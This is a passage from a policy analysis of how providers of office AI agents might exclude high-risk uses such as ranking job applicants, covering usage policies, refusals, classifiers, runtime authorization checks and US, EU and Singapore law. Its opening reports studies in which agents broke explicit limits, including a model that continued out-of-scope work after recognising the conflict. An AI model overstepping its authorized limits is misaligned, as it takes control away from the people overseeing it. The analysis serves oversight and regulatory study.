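The rates come from runs in which agents could reach the objective only by violating a limit, so agents should violate limits less often when a permitted route exists. The rates also depend partly on a language model's reading of the run records. Reaching the objective proved a violation in 227 runs, and the model identified another 331 violations among the runs that had not reached it. A human expert checked 100 of the runs that had not reached the objective and found that the model had missed no violations but had wrongly flagged 14 of the 50 runs it marked as violations.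 The true compliance rates are therefore probably somewhat higher. Still, checking only the results would have missed many of the violations, just as a correct reconciliation sheet would not show the wholesaler which other files its agent had opened.

Having a person involved does not always keep an agent within its task. *Beyond Automation* (2026) studies people who use language models to carry out security tests, and finds that the models did not consistently follow explicit restrictions. In one session, a participant selected an out-of-scope suggestion. The model treated the selection as permission and continued even after it had recognised the conflict with the original limit.

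If the provider of the wholesaler's agent adds a sentence excluding recruitment to the instructions the model receives with every task, that should prevent some rankings. It is better than an exclusion that appears only in a manual the model never receives. Rewriting the sentence in the style of a contract would probably add little. The provider could not treat the sentence as proof that the agent stays within its purpose, because models in these tests ignored explicit limits too often and at very different rates.

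None of these experiments tested an excluded purpose such as recruitment. The limits they set for agents mostly concerned particular systems, files and actions, which are easier to recognise than the point at which summarising CVs becomes choosing between them. A newer model might obey the sentence almost every time, as Astra's result suggests. But the gap between Claude Code and OpenHands means the provider would have to test its own product, and test it again whenever it changed the model or the software around it.

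### Checking every step against the original authorization

The alternative is to enforce the limit outside the model throughout a task. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose a system called Runtime Authorization Consistency (RAC) in *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows*. They use "authorization drift" more broadly than Cao and colleagues do, to include cases where an attacker influences the agent.

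In one example, an office assistant has permanent access to a calendar, email and internal messages. Alice authorizes it only to find free meeting times in her calendar, without reading related messages or contacting anyone. The assistant reads the calendar, searches her email for background, notices a conflict and sends a message to reschedule. Its standing permissions allow all of these calls, so checking each call against them would reveal no violation.

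RAC compares each call with what Alice authorized at the start:

1. A trusted system records the authorization, including the permitted data, actions, purpose and conditions.
2. Before each tool call, software outside the model works out what the call would do. It uses its own records and does not rely on the agent's explanation.
3. It checks that the original authorization covers any data involved, or that the data come from an earlier step it accepted.
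4. It compares the call with the authority carried forward from that earlier step. This authority can stay the same or become narrower, but it can never grow.
5. If any check fails, it blocks the call. Nothing from a blocked call can justify a later one.

Alice's assistant can therefore read the calendar but not search her email, so it does not find the conflict that would have prompted the message.

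The researchers first tried RAC on 1,248 workflows they had designed, 1,008 of which contained a step it should block. RAC caught all of them. The best simpler method, which combined a list of approved tools with a record of data already in use, missed 509. RAC's result mainly confirms that the code works as intended, because the researchers designed the workflows around the rules RAC enforces.

A second test used 300 workflows from a language model that had no information about RAC. The researchers scored only decisions where the tool calls made the right answer clear. RAC blocked 207 of the 223 forbidden steps it encountered, or 92.8 percent, compared with 68.8 percent for the best simpler method. Most of the steps it missed involved incomplete information about where data had come from. In a small trial with a real file server, RAC stopped all nine unsafe steps, out of 29 total steps,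 before they reached the server.

In the second test, RAC refused none of the permitted steps that the researchers scored. But the prototype refuses any step that draws on the results of more than one earlier step. The researchers' example is a summary that combines two reports the agent was separately authorized to read. Reconciling an invoice usually means comparing an attachment from the mailbox with an entry in the ledger, so the prototype would probably block the wholesaler's main task. The researchers say a fix would need explicit rules for merging the authority of several steps, which they leave to future work.

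The checks take less than 0.4 milliseconds for 99 percent of steps, although permanent storage and logging would add to this. Setting up the system would take more effort, because a company has to assign every operation of every tool to a standard type of action and specify which permissions cover it. RAC blocks any operation without an assignment. Like any outside check, it works only on calls that pass through it.

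RAC also works only if someone has written the authorization correctly. It would stop the search of the manager's mailbox if the authorization covered only the contact record, but it cannot detect whether an authorization is broader than the task requires. Cao and colleagues' boundaries are based mostly on unwritten norms. A person or a task-based scoping system would have to turn those norms into explicit permissions before RAC could enforce them.

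At the wholesaler, this kind of check could block one way for the agent to move from clerical work into recruitment. If the manager authorizes the agent only to file applications, RAC would block it from emailing interview invitations, even though its standing permissions include email. RAC would probably not stop the agent from adding "strongest candidate" to a note in the applications folder, because filing applications involves reading the CVs and writing to that folder.

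## Can providers block a use that needs no special tool?

Suppose 40 CVs arrive in the wholesaler's accounts mailbox, which the agent's allow-list lets it read, and the manager asks which five applicants look strongest. The agent opens the attachments and replies in the chat window with five names and a reason for each. It has only read permitted files. If the manager had asked which applicants attached a bookkeeping certificate, the tool calls would have been the same.

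Tool limits control which data an agent can reach and what it can change, but not what it concludes from data it is allowed to read. Many Annex III uses are judgements about a person that fit into one sentence, such as that an applicant is the best of the group, a customer is a poor credit risk or a family does not qualify for housing. For these uses, the provider has to control the request, the answer or the data instead. Tool limits work much better for uses that need special access, such as identifying people by their faces, which requires images of them, or managing a power grid, which requires a connection to its controls.

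### What the usage policies allow

The easiest control for a provider to adopt is a rule about what customers may do. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all have one that covers decisions about people. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed on 20 November. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is older than most of the agents now on sale. Version 2.0 of Microsoft's code of conduct for business customers of its AI services dates from April 2025.

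| Company | Rule | Relevant areas |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A qualified person must "meaningfully review" the recommendation, and the person affected must be told about the AI | "screening, ranking, advancing, or rejecting candidates"; credit decisions and assessments; eligibility for government benefits |
| OpenAI | No "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review" | Employment; "financial activities and credit"; "essential government services" |
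| Google | No automated decisions with a "material detrimental impact on individual rights without human supervision" | Employment; finance; social welfare |
| Microsoft | No decisions or actions "without appropriate human oversight" if they may have a "consequential impact" on someone | "employment opportunities"; "financial position"; "life opportunities", which probably include benefits |

All four companies generally allow these uses if a person is involved. Anthropic is the most specific, requiring a reviewer with the training or experience to evaluate the output and the authority to change it. It waives the review for a few decisions that wholly favour the individual, such as granting a public benefit, but not for hiring or credit.

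Two of the policies have recently become broader. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) referred to "high-stakes decisions", while the new version refers to actions, including transactions and submissions, so it better suits software that does more than give advice. Anthropic's announcement of its 2025 policy said that the requirements for high-risk uses applied only to consumer-facing output, which arguably excluded a shortlist that only the wholesaler's manager sees. The current requirements apply to anyone who uses the products to make such a recommendation. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, counts 11 named areas where the old policy had seven broad categories. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications, but extending the high-risk requirements beyond consumer-facing output is a substantive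 change for an employer.

One clause in OpenAI's policy may ban some assessments of job applicants even when a human reviews them. In a separate list of uses it never allows, OpenAI includes evaluating or classifying individuals based on their "personal traits", and mentions profiling. Ranking applicants by how reliable they seem would fit that description. But OpenAI also lists employment among the areas where it permits automation with human review, so it presumably does not mean to ban all assessment of applicants. A customer would struggle to tell from the text which assessments are banned.

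Anthropic prohibits customers outright from using its models to make or even suggest decisions in one Annex III area, law enforcement and criminal justice, although it can agree different terms with some government customers. Providers can therefore ban a high-risk use entirely. Anthropic has chosen not to do so for hiring, credit or benefits, where many of its customers have legitimate business.

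The Commission's draft guidelines on classification under the AI Act count a usage policy as evidence of intended purpose, and a policy that permits ranking candidates on certain conditions is poor evidence that the provider excludes that use. Human review does not take a system out of the high-risk class. A company that builds an office agent on one of these models and wants to keep it out of that class would need a stricter rule of its own.

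Conditional permission is also hard to enforce. Anthropic has a team that monitors for violations, and Rijo points out that it may now act when it suspects one, whereas the old policy required it to learn of one. Google uses automated systems and human reviewers, according to its help page on the *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. Either company could in principle recognise a ranking from the text of a conversation, which would often be enough to enforce a flat ban. But whether the customer has broken Anthropic's rule depends on whether the manager then read the CVs properly and told the applicants about the AI, and the conversation would not show either.

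### When different wording changes the use

A manager who knows that the agent may not rank applicants could ask it to summarise their strengths. Whether this is a different use depends partly on whose rules apply. Anthropic exempts "internal drafting, research, summarization, or analysis" that is not itself the final recommendation. It also exempts carrying out a decision that a person has already made, and applying a fixed rule that leaves the model no judgement about the individual. The Commission's draft asks instead how far the output influences the choice. The two approaches would probably treat some common requests as follows:

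| Request about the 40 applicants | Anthropic's requirements for high-risk uses | Commission's draft guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| "Rank them" | Apply | High-risk |
| "Summarise each one's strengths" | Do not apply if the summary is only internal analysis | Exempt if factual and read alongside the CVs, high-risk if it shapes the shortlist |
| "Take out anyone without a bookkeeping certificate" | Probably do not apply, because the rule is fixed | Probably high-risk, because it settles who is considered |
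| "Write to the 35 people I turned down" | Do not apply | Probably exempt |

The summary is the hardest request on this list because its class depends on whether the manager also reads the CVs, and the request and reply can be identical either way.

Some rewordings leave the use unchanged. If an agent scores each CV from one to ten, anyone can sort the scores into a ranking. Removing the applicants' names does not help either, since "applicant 17 is the strongest" is still an evaluation of a person. A provider therefore cannot assume that every rewording gets round the exclusion, or that every summary is harmless.

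### The comparison with weapons

Models refuse to explain how to make bombs, and Dantas infers from this that providers can also block high-risk uses. BSA, however, maintains that no provider can "technically foreclose every foreseeable high-risk use".

Dantas is probably right about plain requests. To train a refusal, a developer gives the model examples of requests it should decline and similar ones it should answer, and rewards the correct response to each. "Rank these 40 applicants" is as easy to recognise as a request for a bomb design. The Commission's draft already describes a chatbot that declines to give voting advice, which is a refusal based on an Annex III use.

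Requests for help with weapons are unusually easy to refuse. Very few customers need a model that can design a bomb, so the developer can train the model to refuse everyone. Both OpenAI and Anthropic ban weapons development. Choosing between job applicants, by contrast, is lawful and common. Some vendors build dedicated recruitment tools on the same general models and will have to put them through the Act's conformity assessment. A model that refused to rank people would make those tools useless. The refusal therefore has to be built into individual products rather than the model, and a small company that licenses its model may have no way to retrain it.

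A working bomb design is dangerous whoever receives it, so a model can classify the answer largely by its contents. The risk category of a CV assessment depends on who asks for it and why, and the agent may not have that information. The assessment is outside the Commission's recruitment use case if a candidate wants to improve an application, but high-risk if an employer wants to choose whom to interview. Similarly, a self-employed customer might ask for an assessment of their finances before applying for a loan, and a lender might ask for the same assessment in order to refuse the loan.

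Weapons refusals have unclear boundaries because research on diseases and computer security overlaps with dangerous work. Anthropic therefore lets customers in those two fields apply for adjusted safeguards. An agent provider could do the same for recruitment. Its standard agent would decline to evaluate applicants, and an employer that wanted this function would have to obtain a separate version that the provider had assessed as a high-risk system. This is close to one of the choices Dantas offers providers, and it is more promising than training alone because the provider checks the customer once instead of guessing the purpose of every request.

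How much legitimate work a refusal blocks depends on what the agent is for. An agent sold only for reconciling invoices could refuse to evaluate any person, and its customers would hardly notice. A general office agent also has to schedule interviews, correct the language of a finished promotion report, help an employee with a CV and perhaps pick the office football team. Customers have less reason to buy it the more of this work it refuses by mistake.

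Providers will tolerate more wrongly blocked requests when the risk is weapons, because a single failure to block could kill many people. Failing to block a ranking may lose someone a job, which is serious for that person, but companies are unlikely to accept constant interruptions to their personnel work to prevent it. Dantas's comparison is therefore strongest for narrow agents and weakest for the general ones that paragraph 12 is mainly about. BSA is right that nobody can block every high-risk use of a general agent, but that doesn't justify leaving the obvious ones unblocked.

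### What tests on ordinary requests have measured

A model that had learned enough about the law might decline unlawful work without special training. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this. The researchers wrote 60 ordinary requests to agents working for organisations in the EU, then generated variations to bring the total to 600. The requests cover six areas of law, including data protection, consumer protection and discrimination. Those on discrimination involve screening job applicants.

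The agent could carry out every request either lawfully or unlawfully, depending on the settings it chose for its tools. In one published example, an insurer's agent has to summarise a video of a car accident, including the relevant sounds. It fails if it turns on voice detection, because the people recorded have not consented to that. The researchers ran each request ten times on seven models and counted a trial as unlawful if any tool call contained a forbidden setting.

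The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted lawfully in 55.3 percent of trials, and the worst, Qwen3 14B, in 38.1 percent. Larger models did not do consistently better. Among the three Qwen models, the smallest had the highest score, at 52.7 percent. Adding the text of the relevant laws to Gemini's instructions and telling it to comply made a negligible difference. Pasting Annex III into an agent's instructions is therefore unlikely to help much.

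The same models would probably act lawfully more often in a real office. The researchers' published instructions told the insurance agent to be as comprehensive as possible, to call a tool immediately and not to ask for permission, all of which encourage it to collect too much. They also applied the law strictly. Lichkovski and colleagues acknowledge that data-protection law allows some of the processing they counted as unlawful if there is a suitable justification. The models date from 2025 or earlier and are well behind those on sale in December 2026.

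For controlling purpose, the benchmark's more important limitation is that it measures how lawfully agents do a job, not whether they refuse one that their provider has excluded. If a model did not call the tool that a request required, the researchers discarded the trial, so an agent that declined to screen applicants would not appear in the results. In the worst category, only around 30 percent of trials on the expanded requests included the required call. The scoring also covers only tool settings, so a ranking in the agent's reply would not count.

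Besides their risky sequences, Bisconti and colleagues gave agents harmless office tasks set in the Act's high-risk areas. The agents refused only five of 1,020. Wrongly refusing harmless tasks makes an agent less useful, so the low rate is good. It also suggests that a sensitive setting does not by itself make a model cautious, so a provider that wants its agent to decline recruitment work has to add that behaviour deliberately.

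A provider that excludes ranking job applicants could test that exclusion with fairly little effort. It would give the agent one set of CVs and matched requests to rank the applicants, summarise them or only check that each application is complete. It would also include vague requests, such as "get the bookkeeper vacancy sorted by Friday". The provider would need to report both the share of rankings that got through and the share of permitted tasks that the agent refused.

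### Classifiers that read the request and the reply

A company that cannot retrain its model can add a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that reads a conversation and estimates how likely it is to belong to a category such as "evaluating job applicants". If the estimate is above a threshold, ordinary software blocks the reply, asks the user a question or makes a record for later. Similarly, Microsoft already requires companies that build on its services to apply strong technical controls to inputs and outputs to reduce "misuse beyond the application's intended purpose". Because the requirement is to reduce misuse, a classifier that misses some cases could still satisfy it.

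A classifier that reads only the request will catch "rank these people" but probably miss "get this vacancy sorted by Friday". A classifier that also reads the reply works better, because it can recognise five names with reasons as a shortlist, however the manager worded the request. If the agent books three interviews without writing a shortlist, the classifier also needs the agent's tool calls. Even then, it could not determine whether the manager will read the CVs or only the agent's summaries of them.

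The errors are easier to judge with some invented numbers. Suppose that staff at a large company send an agent 1,000 requests about job applicants in a month, and that 100 of them ask it to evaluate people. A classifier catches 90 percent of those and wrongly stops 10 percent of the rest:

- It blocks 90 evaluations and lets 10 through.
- It also blocks 90 of the 900 permitted requests, so half of all its blocks are mistakes.
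- If each missed evaluation covers 40 applicants, the agent still assesses 400 people that month.

Raising the threshold would annoy fewer staff but let more evaluations through, much as in Noyan's experiment with permissions. A provider can make this trade-off less severe by having the agent ask in uncertain cases, "Are you using this to choose between applicants?" and stop only if the answer is yes. Some people will answer carelessly or untruthfully. But an employer whose staff have seen that question 50 times could hardly claim it did not know how they were using the agent. That would matter under Article 25 if the authorities had to establish who changed the purpose.

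A block also does not reliably show that a customer has broken a rule. Anthropic tells users in its policy that triggering one of its real-time safeguards does not in itself indicate a violation. Conversely, a request the provider has excluded may still pass the classifier. A provider that relies on a classifier should therefore keep the written exclusion in its manual and contract.

### Keeping the data away from the agent

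The remaining option is to design the product so that the agent never receives the information it would need to judge a person. The software that passes attachments to the model could check for CVs first and hold them back. Detecting a CV is easier for a classifier than recognising a use, because a CV looks the same whether the manager wants to rank, file or summarise it. The same check could cover uploaded files and pasted text, which an allow-list does not cover.

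Withholding job applications from the agent also prevents it from doing permitted tasks with them. The wholesaler could no longer use it to file applications by vacancy, although the Commission's draft exempts that work. For an agent sold mainly for bookkeeping, this is a small loss and probably better than relying on a classifier that makes mistakes every week. Housing benefit applications and students' exam papers are similarly recognisable, so a provider could withhold those too.

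Credit assessments are much harder to block, because the agent needs the customers' payment records for bookkeeping. The provider could remove bank statements and other personal documents. Under the draft guidelines, an assessment based only on business records might then not count as evaluating a natural person. But the customer would still receive the same refusal from an agent that its provider sold for matching invoices.

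## Would classifying by actual use, data or capability work better?

If the agent's provider properly excluded credit assessment from its intended purpose, the AI Act's high-risk rules do not protect the customer who was refused credit, because those rules depend on how the provider described the product. Other laws depend on the decision about the customer, the data used to make it, the model's capabilities or the kind of business that uses the model.

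| What sets off the duties | Example | Who has them | When they begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared purpose | AI Act, high-risk rules | Mainly the provider | Before sale |
| A decision about a person | Colorado's 2026 law | Mainly the business that decides | Before the decision, with more after a refusal |
| The purpose of using personal data | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | The organisation that decides why and how to use the data | At collection, and again at each new use |
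| What a model can do | AI Act, systemic-risk rules | The model's developer | When the model crosses a threshold or the Commission designates it |
| A regulated activity | Financial supervision | The licensed firm | For as long as it carries on the activity |

### Colorado regulates the decision

Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, covered high-risk systems, as the EU's does, but never took effect. The state postponed it from February to 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. A federal court then blocked its enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and the governor signed a replacement on 14 May. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a pending lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay the new law too. On 20 November, however, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from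 DC* (2026) still gave the new law's starting date as 1 January 2027.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies when all of the following are true:

1. Software processes personal data and produces an output that helps someone make a decision about an individual.
2. The decision affects the individual's access to education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential public services, or the terms on offer.
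3. The output "materially influences" the decision, which means that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people.

If the wholesaler does business in Colorado and its manager interviews the people on the agent's shortlist, the law applies to the wholesaler, whatever the provider wrote in the manual. It applies whether the company planned this or one employee pasted in 40 CVs. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, define "deploy" as using the technology in a way that materially influences such a decision. Colorado therefore doesn't have to settle how deliberate a change of purpose must be, which Article 25 of the AI Act leaves open. The statute also covers an "action" about a person, so it probably covers an agent that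 sends out the interview invitations itself.

The self-employed customer would probably be better off as well. The statute protects any individual when a business evaluates their access to one of the listed services, and the August draft counts an extension of credit as a financial service. The European Commission's draft guidelines seem to exempt an assessment that uses only business records, but neither the statute nor the August draft does.

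The wholesaler would have to give notice that it uses such a system, and a prominent public posting would be enough. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, it would have to describe the decision and the system's role in it. The applicant could then have wrong data corrected and ask for a human review, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The statute doesn't require anyone to test beforehand whether the agent treats men and women alike. The repealed law required users of AI systems to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, as Scace points out, so this gap is a political choice rather than an inevitable result of regulating decisions.

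### Declared purpose comes back in

Colorado's new law still uses intended purpose to determine developers' obligations. A developer has to give its customers documentation only for uses it marketed, configured, sold or licensed the system for, or that meet similar criteria. It also isn't liable under the law for discrimination that results from a use it never intended or advertised.

Purpose also matters to general-purpose chatbots. The statute excludes technology that communicates with consumers in natural language to answer questions, make recommendations or generate content, on two conditions:

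- Nobody contracts, advertises, markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions.
- An acceptable-use policy prohibits the use of its content in those decisions.

The usage policies of Anthropic and OpenAI probably fail the second condition, because they permit hiring and credit decisions if a qualified person reviews them. This has little effect on the two companies, because a chatbot outside the exclusion still creates no duties until somebody uses it for a consequential decision, and even then the developer owes documentation only if it sold the chatbot for that use. An office agent may not fit the exclusion in any case, since making payments and booking interviews go beyond generating content.

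The first condition is badly drafted because it refers to the intention of "a person", which could include the employer. If it does, the exclusion disappears as soon as an employer decides to rank applicants with the chatbot, so it would hardly ever protect a real use. If "a person" means only the seller, an employer could escape the law by breaking the chatbot's usage policy. A better statute would exclude the seller and keep the employer covered, but this one excludes the technology itself.

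It is also unclear whether advertising an agent for "any office work" counts as marketing it for hiring. The European Commission answers that question for the EU in its draft paragraph 12. Colorado's August draft would require developers to list the types of decisions a system is and is not intended for, but this would help only once a developer accepts that the law applies to it.

### How much influence is enough?

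A law about automated decisions has to distinguish software that influences a decision from software that is merely in use at the time. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two standards. Under the stricter one, an output counts unless its effect was trivial, even if other factors mattered more. Under the looser one, it may not count if independent information played a significantly larger role. The Department chose the looser standard in its revised draft of 6 October, according to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce. Colorado has to adopt final rules by 1 January and appears not to have published any by early December.

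Under both standards, a ranking is presumed to have influenced the decision if it concerned the applicant, the decision-maker looked at it, and the outcome was consistent with it. The employer can rebut this presumption by showing, for example, that the decision-maker studied other substantial information and had the authority and knowledge to decide independently.

Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, and arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose the agent names five of the 40 applicants, and the manager glances at the list and then picks five people by lottery. On average, about 31 of the 35 people the agent passed over would still be rejected, and their rejections would be consistent with the ranking but not caused by it. The presumption is still defensible, because the manager knows how the decision was made and the applicant has no way to find out. A manager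 who read the CVs should be able to show it fairly easily.

Summaries are hard to classify here too. Colorado excludes tools that people use "solely" to summarise or organise information, but the August notice treats any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion" as an inference that can influence a decision. A tool that lists each applicant's qualifications should therefore qualify for the exclusion, but one that writes a paragraph on each applicant's strengths probably doesn't.

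CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, wants the rules to presume that general-purpose tools fall outside the law whenever a human keeps full authority over the decision. That would remove most of the law's effect on office agents, since almost every manager has the authority to ignore an agent's shortlist. It would be more reasonable to ask whether the manager used that authority.

California comes closer to what CCIA wants. Its rules for automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027, but they cover only technology that substantially replaces human decision-making. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a system falls outside the rules if a human reviewer can interpret its output, analyses it with other relevant information and can change the decision. A small wholesaler would normally be exempt, because the rules apply only to businesses with about $28 million in annual revenue, data on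 100,000 consumers or households, or more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

A manager's careful reading of the CVs can therefore take the ranking outside the law in California and may do so in Colorado, but it does not change the agent's class under the AI Act. The difference makes some sense, because a regulator examining a past decision can check whether the review happened, while a provider classifying a product before sale has only a promise that somebody will review its output.

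### What data protection law would catch

The GDPR, the EU's general law on personal data, also relies on purpose, but it looks at the purpose for which data is collected rather than the purpose of a product. Under Article 5(1)(b), an organisation may collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not later use the data in ways incompatible with them. The duty falls on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use the data. For the CVs and customer records, that is normally the wholesaler.

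If the wholesaler wants to use data for something new, and has neither consent nor a specific law to rely on, Article 6(4) requires it to consider:

- how closely the old and new purposes are connected
- how it obtained the data, and what its relationship with the person is
- how sensitive the data are
- what the new use could mean for the person
- whether protections such as encryption are in place

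Under this test, the purpose of the 40 applicants' data has not changed, even though the agent is doing something its provider excluded. The applicants sent their CVs so that the wholesaler could choose a bookkeeper, and the agent used them to help with that choice. Purpose limitation would matter if the agent searched the same CVs for sales leads.

The customer's data are a closer case. Judging credit from a record of paid invoices is closely connected to the reason for keeping the record, and most business customers would expect it. The wholesaler would find the use much harder to defend if the customer had once mentioned an illness to explain a late payment and the agent counted the illness against them. Purpose limitation is effective against the reuse of data by an agent that works across a whole office, but it often doesn't prevent a sensitive decision made with data collected for that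 purpose. A separate GDPR rule, Article 22, restricts decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, but only if they are based solely on automated processing. It could apply if the agent rejected applicants by itself.

Data protection authorities have begun to apply these principles to agents. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the UK's version of the GDPR, lists among the new risks that organisations will define purposes "too broadly" in order "to allow for open-ended tasks and general-purpose agents". The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) concludes that an organisation should set a specific purpose for each activity, give the agent only the data that activity needs, and enforce these limits in the software. The ICO's report is not formal guidance, as Slaughter and May points out, but it indicates how the regulator is thinking.

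Under data protection law, a controller that gives "any office work" as its reason for processing personal data has probably not specified a purpose, whereas a provider that promises "any office work" has still declared one under the AI Act. The Commission's draft attaches more duties to such a broad purpose.

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), addresses the agent's memory. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the authority is concerned that an agent serving several activities may mix their purposes, which calls for logical or technical separation. At the wholesaler, that would mean keeping the agent's notes on late payments away from any task that doesn't need them. The authority also expects organisations to know which sources an agent consulted, what it reused from memory and which tools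 it called. Organisations that cannot reconstruct this will find it harder to show that they respected purpose limitation, according to apd.cat's *1 call from an AI agent = 1 new data output*. Unlike the AI Act's logging rules, this expectation applies whether or not the agent is high-risk.

### Why capability is the wrong test for one rejection

The AI Act already regulates some models by what they can do. A general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. The European Commission can also designate other models of equivalent capability or impact. It says a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in that designation, so features that make a model useful in an agent can also bring it under these rules.

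The developer then has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply whatever purpose anyone declares, which is an advantage for dangers that do not depend on a customer's plans. For example, a model that can break into a company's network is dangerous even if it is described as an accounting assistant. The code of practice for these models concentrates on loss of control, harmful manipulation, and help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction.

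An unfair rejection is not a systemic risk as the Act defines it, because a single bad shortlist does not have effects that can spread at scale. Ranking 40 CVs also takes very little capability, so a small model far below the threshold can do it, though perhaps less well than a large one. And the rules bind the model's developer, who usually doesn't know that a wholesaler has a vacancy.

There is a possible exception. If thousands of employers used agents built on the same model, and the model consistently marked down applicants with career breaks, the harm would be widespread, and the Act's definition of systemic risk includes effects on fundamental rights. The developer could test for such a pattern. But it would be testing the model without the instructions, CVs and job descriptions that affect how a particular agent ranks people, so even a good result would give the wholesaler's applicants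 little assurance that its agent would rank them fairly.

Lowering the threshold would not help much. If ranking people were the relevant capability, practically every language model would qualify, and the provider of an invoice agent would have the same duties as a recruitment company.

### Financial firms answer for whatever tool they use

Financial supervisors mostly regulate activities, regardless of how the software is classified. A firm needs permission to trade securities or advise investors, and the rules on those activities apply to the firm whether an employee, a spreadsheet or an agent does the work.

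*Emerging Trend in GenAI*, from FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US securities brokers, applies this to agents. It warns that agents may act "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority", and that they lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. The warning also appears in FINRA's oversight report for 2026, published in December 2025. FINRA did not propose a new category of regulated AI. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda* reports that FINRA wants firms to test for accuracy and bias, log prompts and outputs, and make sure existing rules on supervision, record-keeping and fair dealing still hold.

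This helps with general agents because the duty does not lapse when the agent moves to a different task within the firm's regulated business, and the firm cannot defend itself by pointing to the provider's manual. The regulator already examines these firms and can ask for their records, so it doesn't have to wait for a complaint.

This approach is limited because most businesses have no such supervisor. A wholesaler, for example, doesn't need a licence to hire bookkeepers. The nearest equivalent is discrimination law, which also binds the employer whatever tool it uses. Colorado's new statute expressly states that using automated technology is no excuse. But discrimination law normally depends on someone bringing a case, and a rejected applicant rarely has the evidence. Licensing every employer would solve that problem but impose an unreasonable burden.

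### Singapore starts with access

Singapore has no comparable legal trigger. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced a framework that the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) developed as guidance for organisations that deploy agents. The framework recommends assessing an agent by the scope of its actions, whether they can be reversed and how autonomously it works. It also recommends limiting the agent's tools and its access to other systems at the planning stage.

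The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) lists further measures from the framework, including standard operating procedures, a way to take a malfunctioning agent offline, and a unique identity for each agent. A company can adopt these measures without deciding whether a shortlist is a preparatory task, and unlike a notice after a rejection, they are in place before anything goes wrong.

Like an allow-list, the framework can miss an agent that ranks applicants in a chat window. It is also voluntary, so the companies that follow it are likely to be the ones that were already careful.

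### Combining the triggers without duplicate duties

Unlike the alternatives, classifying by declared purpose can make a provider test how an agent ranks people before it ranks anyone, which is an advantage for the wholesaler's applicants. Capability rules also apply early, but they cover other harms. The weakness of declared purpose is still that customers can ignore a provider's exclusion of a use.

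Colorado's approach classifies by actual use, but it works only if the employer notices that use. An employer that doesn't know its staff rank applicants with an agent will not send the notices, and the applicants will not know they should have received one. Enforcement is unlikely to catch these cases. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and the legislature budgeted $46,190 and four-tenths of a full-time post for the first year of this work. Crenshaw quotes the Department's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", which do not include accidental changes of use.

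The two approaches fit together fairly well because they mostly bind different companies. The EU could keep the provider's duties before sale and add a small duty for deployers. If an agent materially influenced a decision listed in Annex III, the deployer would have to tell the person affected and keep the request and the output, whether or not the agent was sold as high-risk. This would cover the applicant ranked by an agent whose provider had excluded that use. It would not make anyone test the agent, and careless employers would still overlook the duty. But an employer can add "did AI help with this?" to its rejection letter template much more easily than it can interpret Article 25.

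Duplication would mainly affect deployers, who could owe a person similar information under several laws. Colorado sensibly excuses a lender that must already send a notice under federal credit law from sending a second one, if the first contains the information the state requires. In an example from the August draft, an employer uses software to pick 10 of 87 applicants for interview and owes the other 77 a notice under federal law on background reports. The employer can add the state's information about the system and the applicant's rights to that notice. The EU could similarly let one notice satisfy the proposed duty, the AI Act's existing duty for high-risk systems and, where it applies, the GDPR. The Act already does something similar for banks, which meet its duty to monitor high-risk systems by complying with financial rules on internal governance.

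One authority could also examine the same records under more than one law. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data and, as its *Towards trustworthy AI in the EU public administration* (2026) describes, has also become the market surveillance authority for their AI systems. If an EU agency's office agent begins to rank job applicants, the EDPS can investigate both the agent's use of data and its classification. At national level, these responsibilities are more divided between authorities.

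The two assessments should stay separate. Both laws use the word "purpose", but one assessment covers whether the wholesaler may reuse a customer's payment history, and the other covers whether an agent judges creditworthiness accurately. A single list of the agent's data, its actions and the people it affects could supply the facts for both.

Getting information from developers is harder. Colorado's August draft would require a company that builds a product on other companies' language models to collect the available documentation on any component the law covers, and to pass it on if it markets the product for consequential decisions. Customers would then not have to repeat all the testing. But a developer that never marketed its agent for hiring would not have to give any information to an employer that uses it that way, just as the AI Act exempts a provider that has forbidden high-risk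 use.
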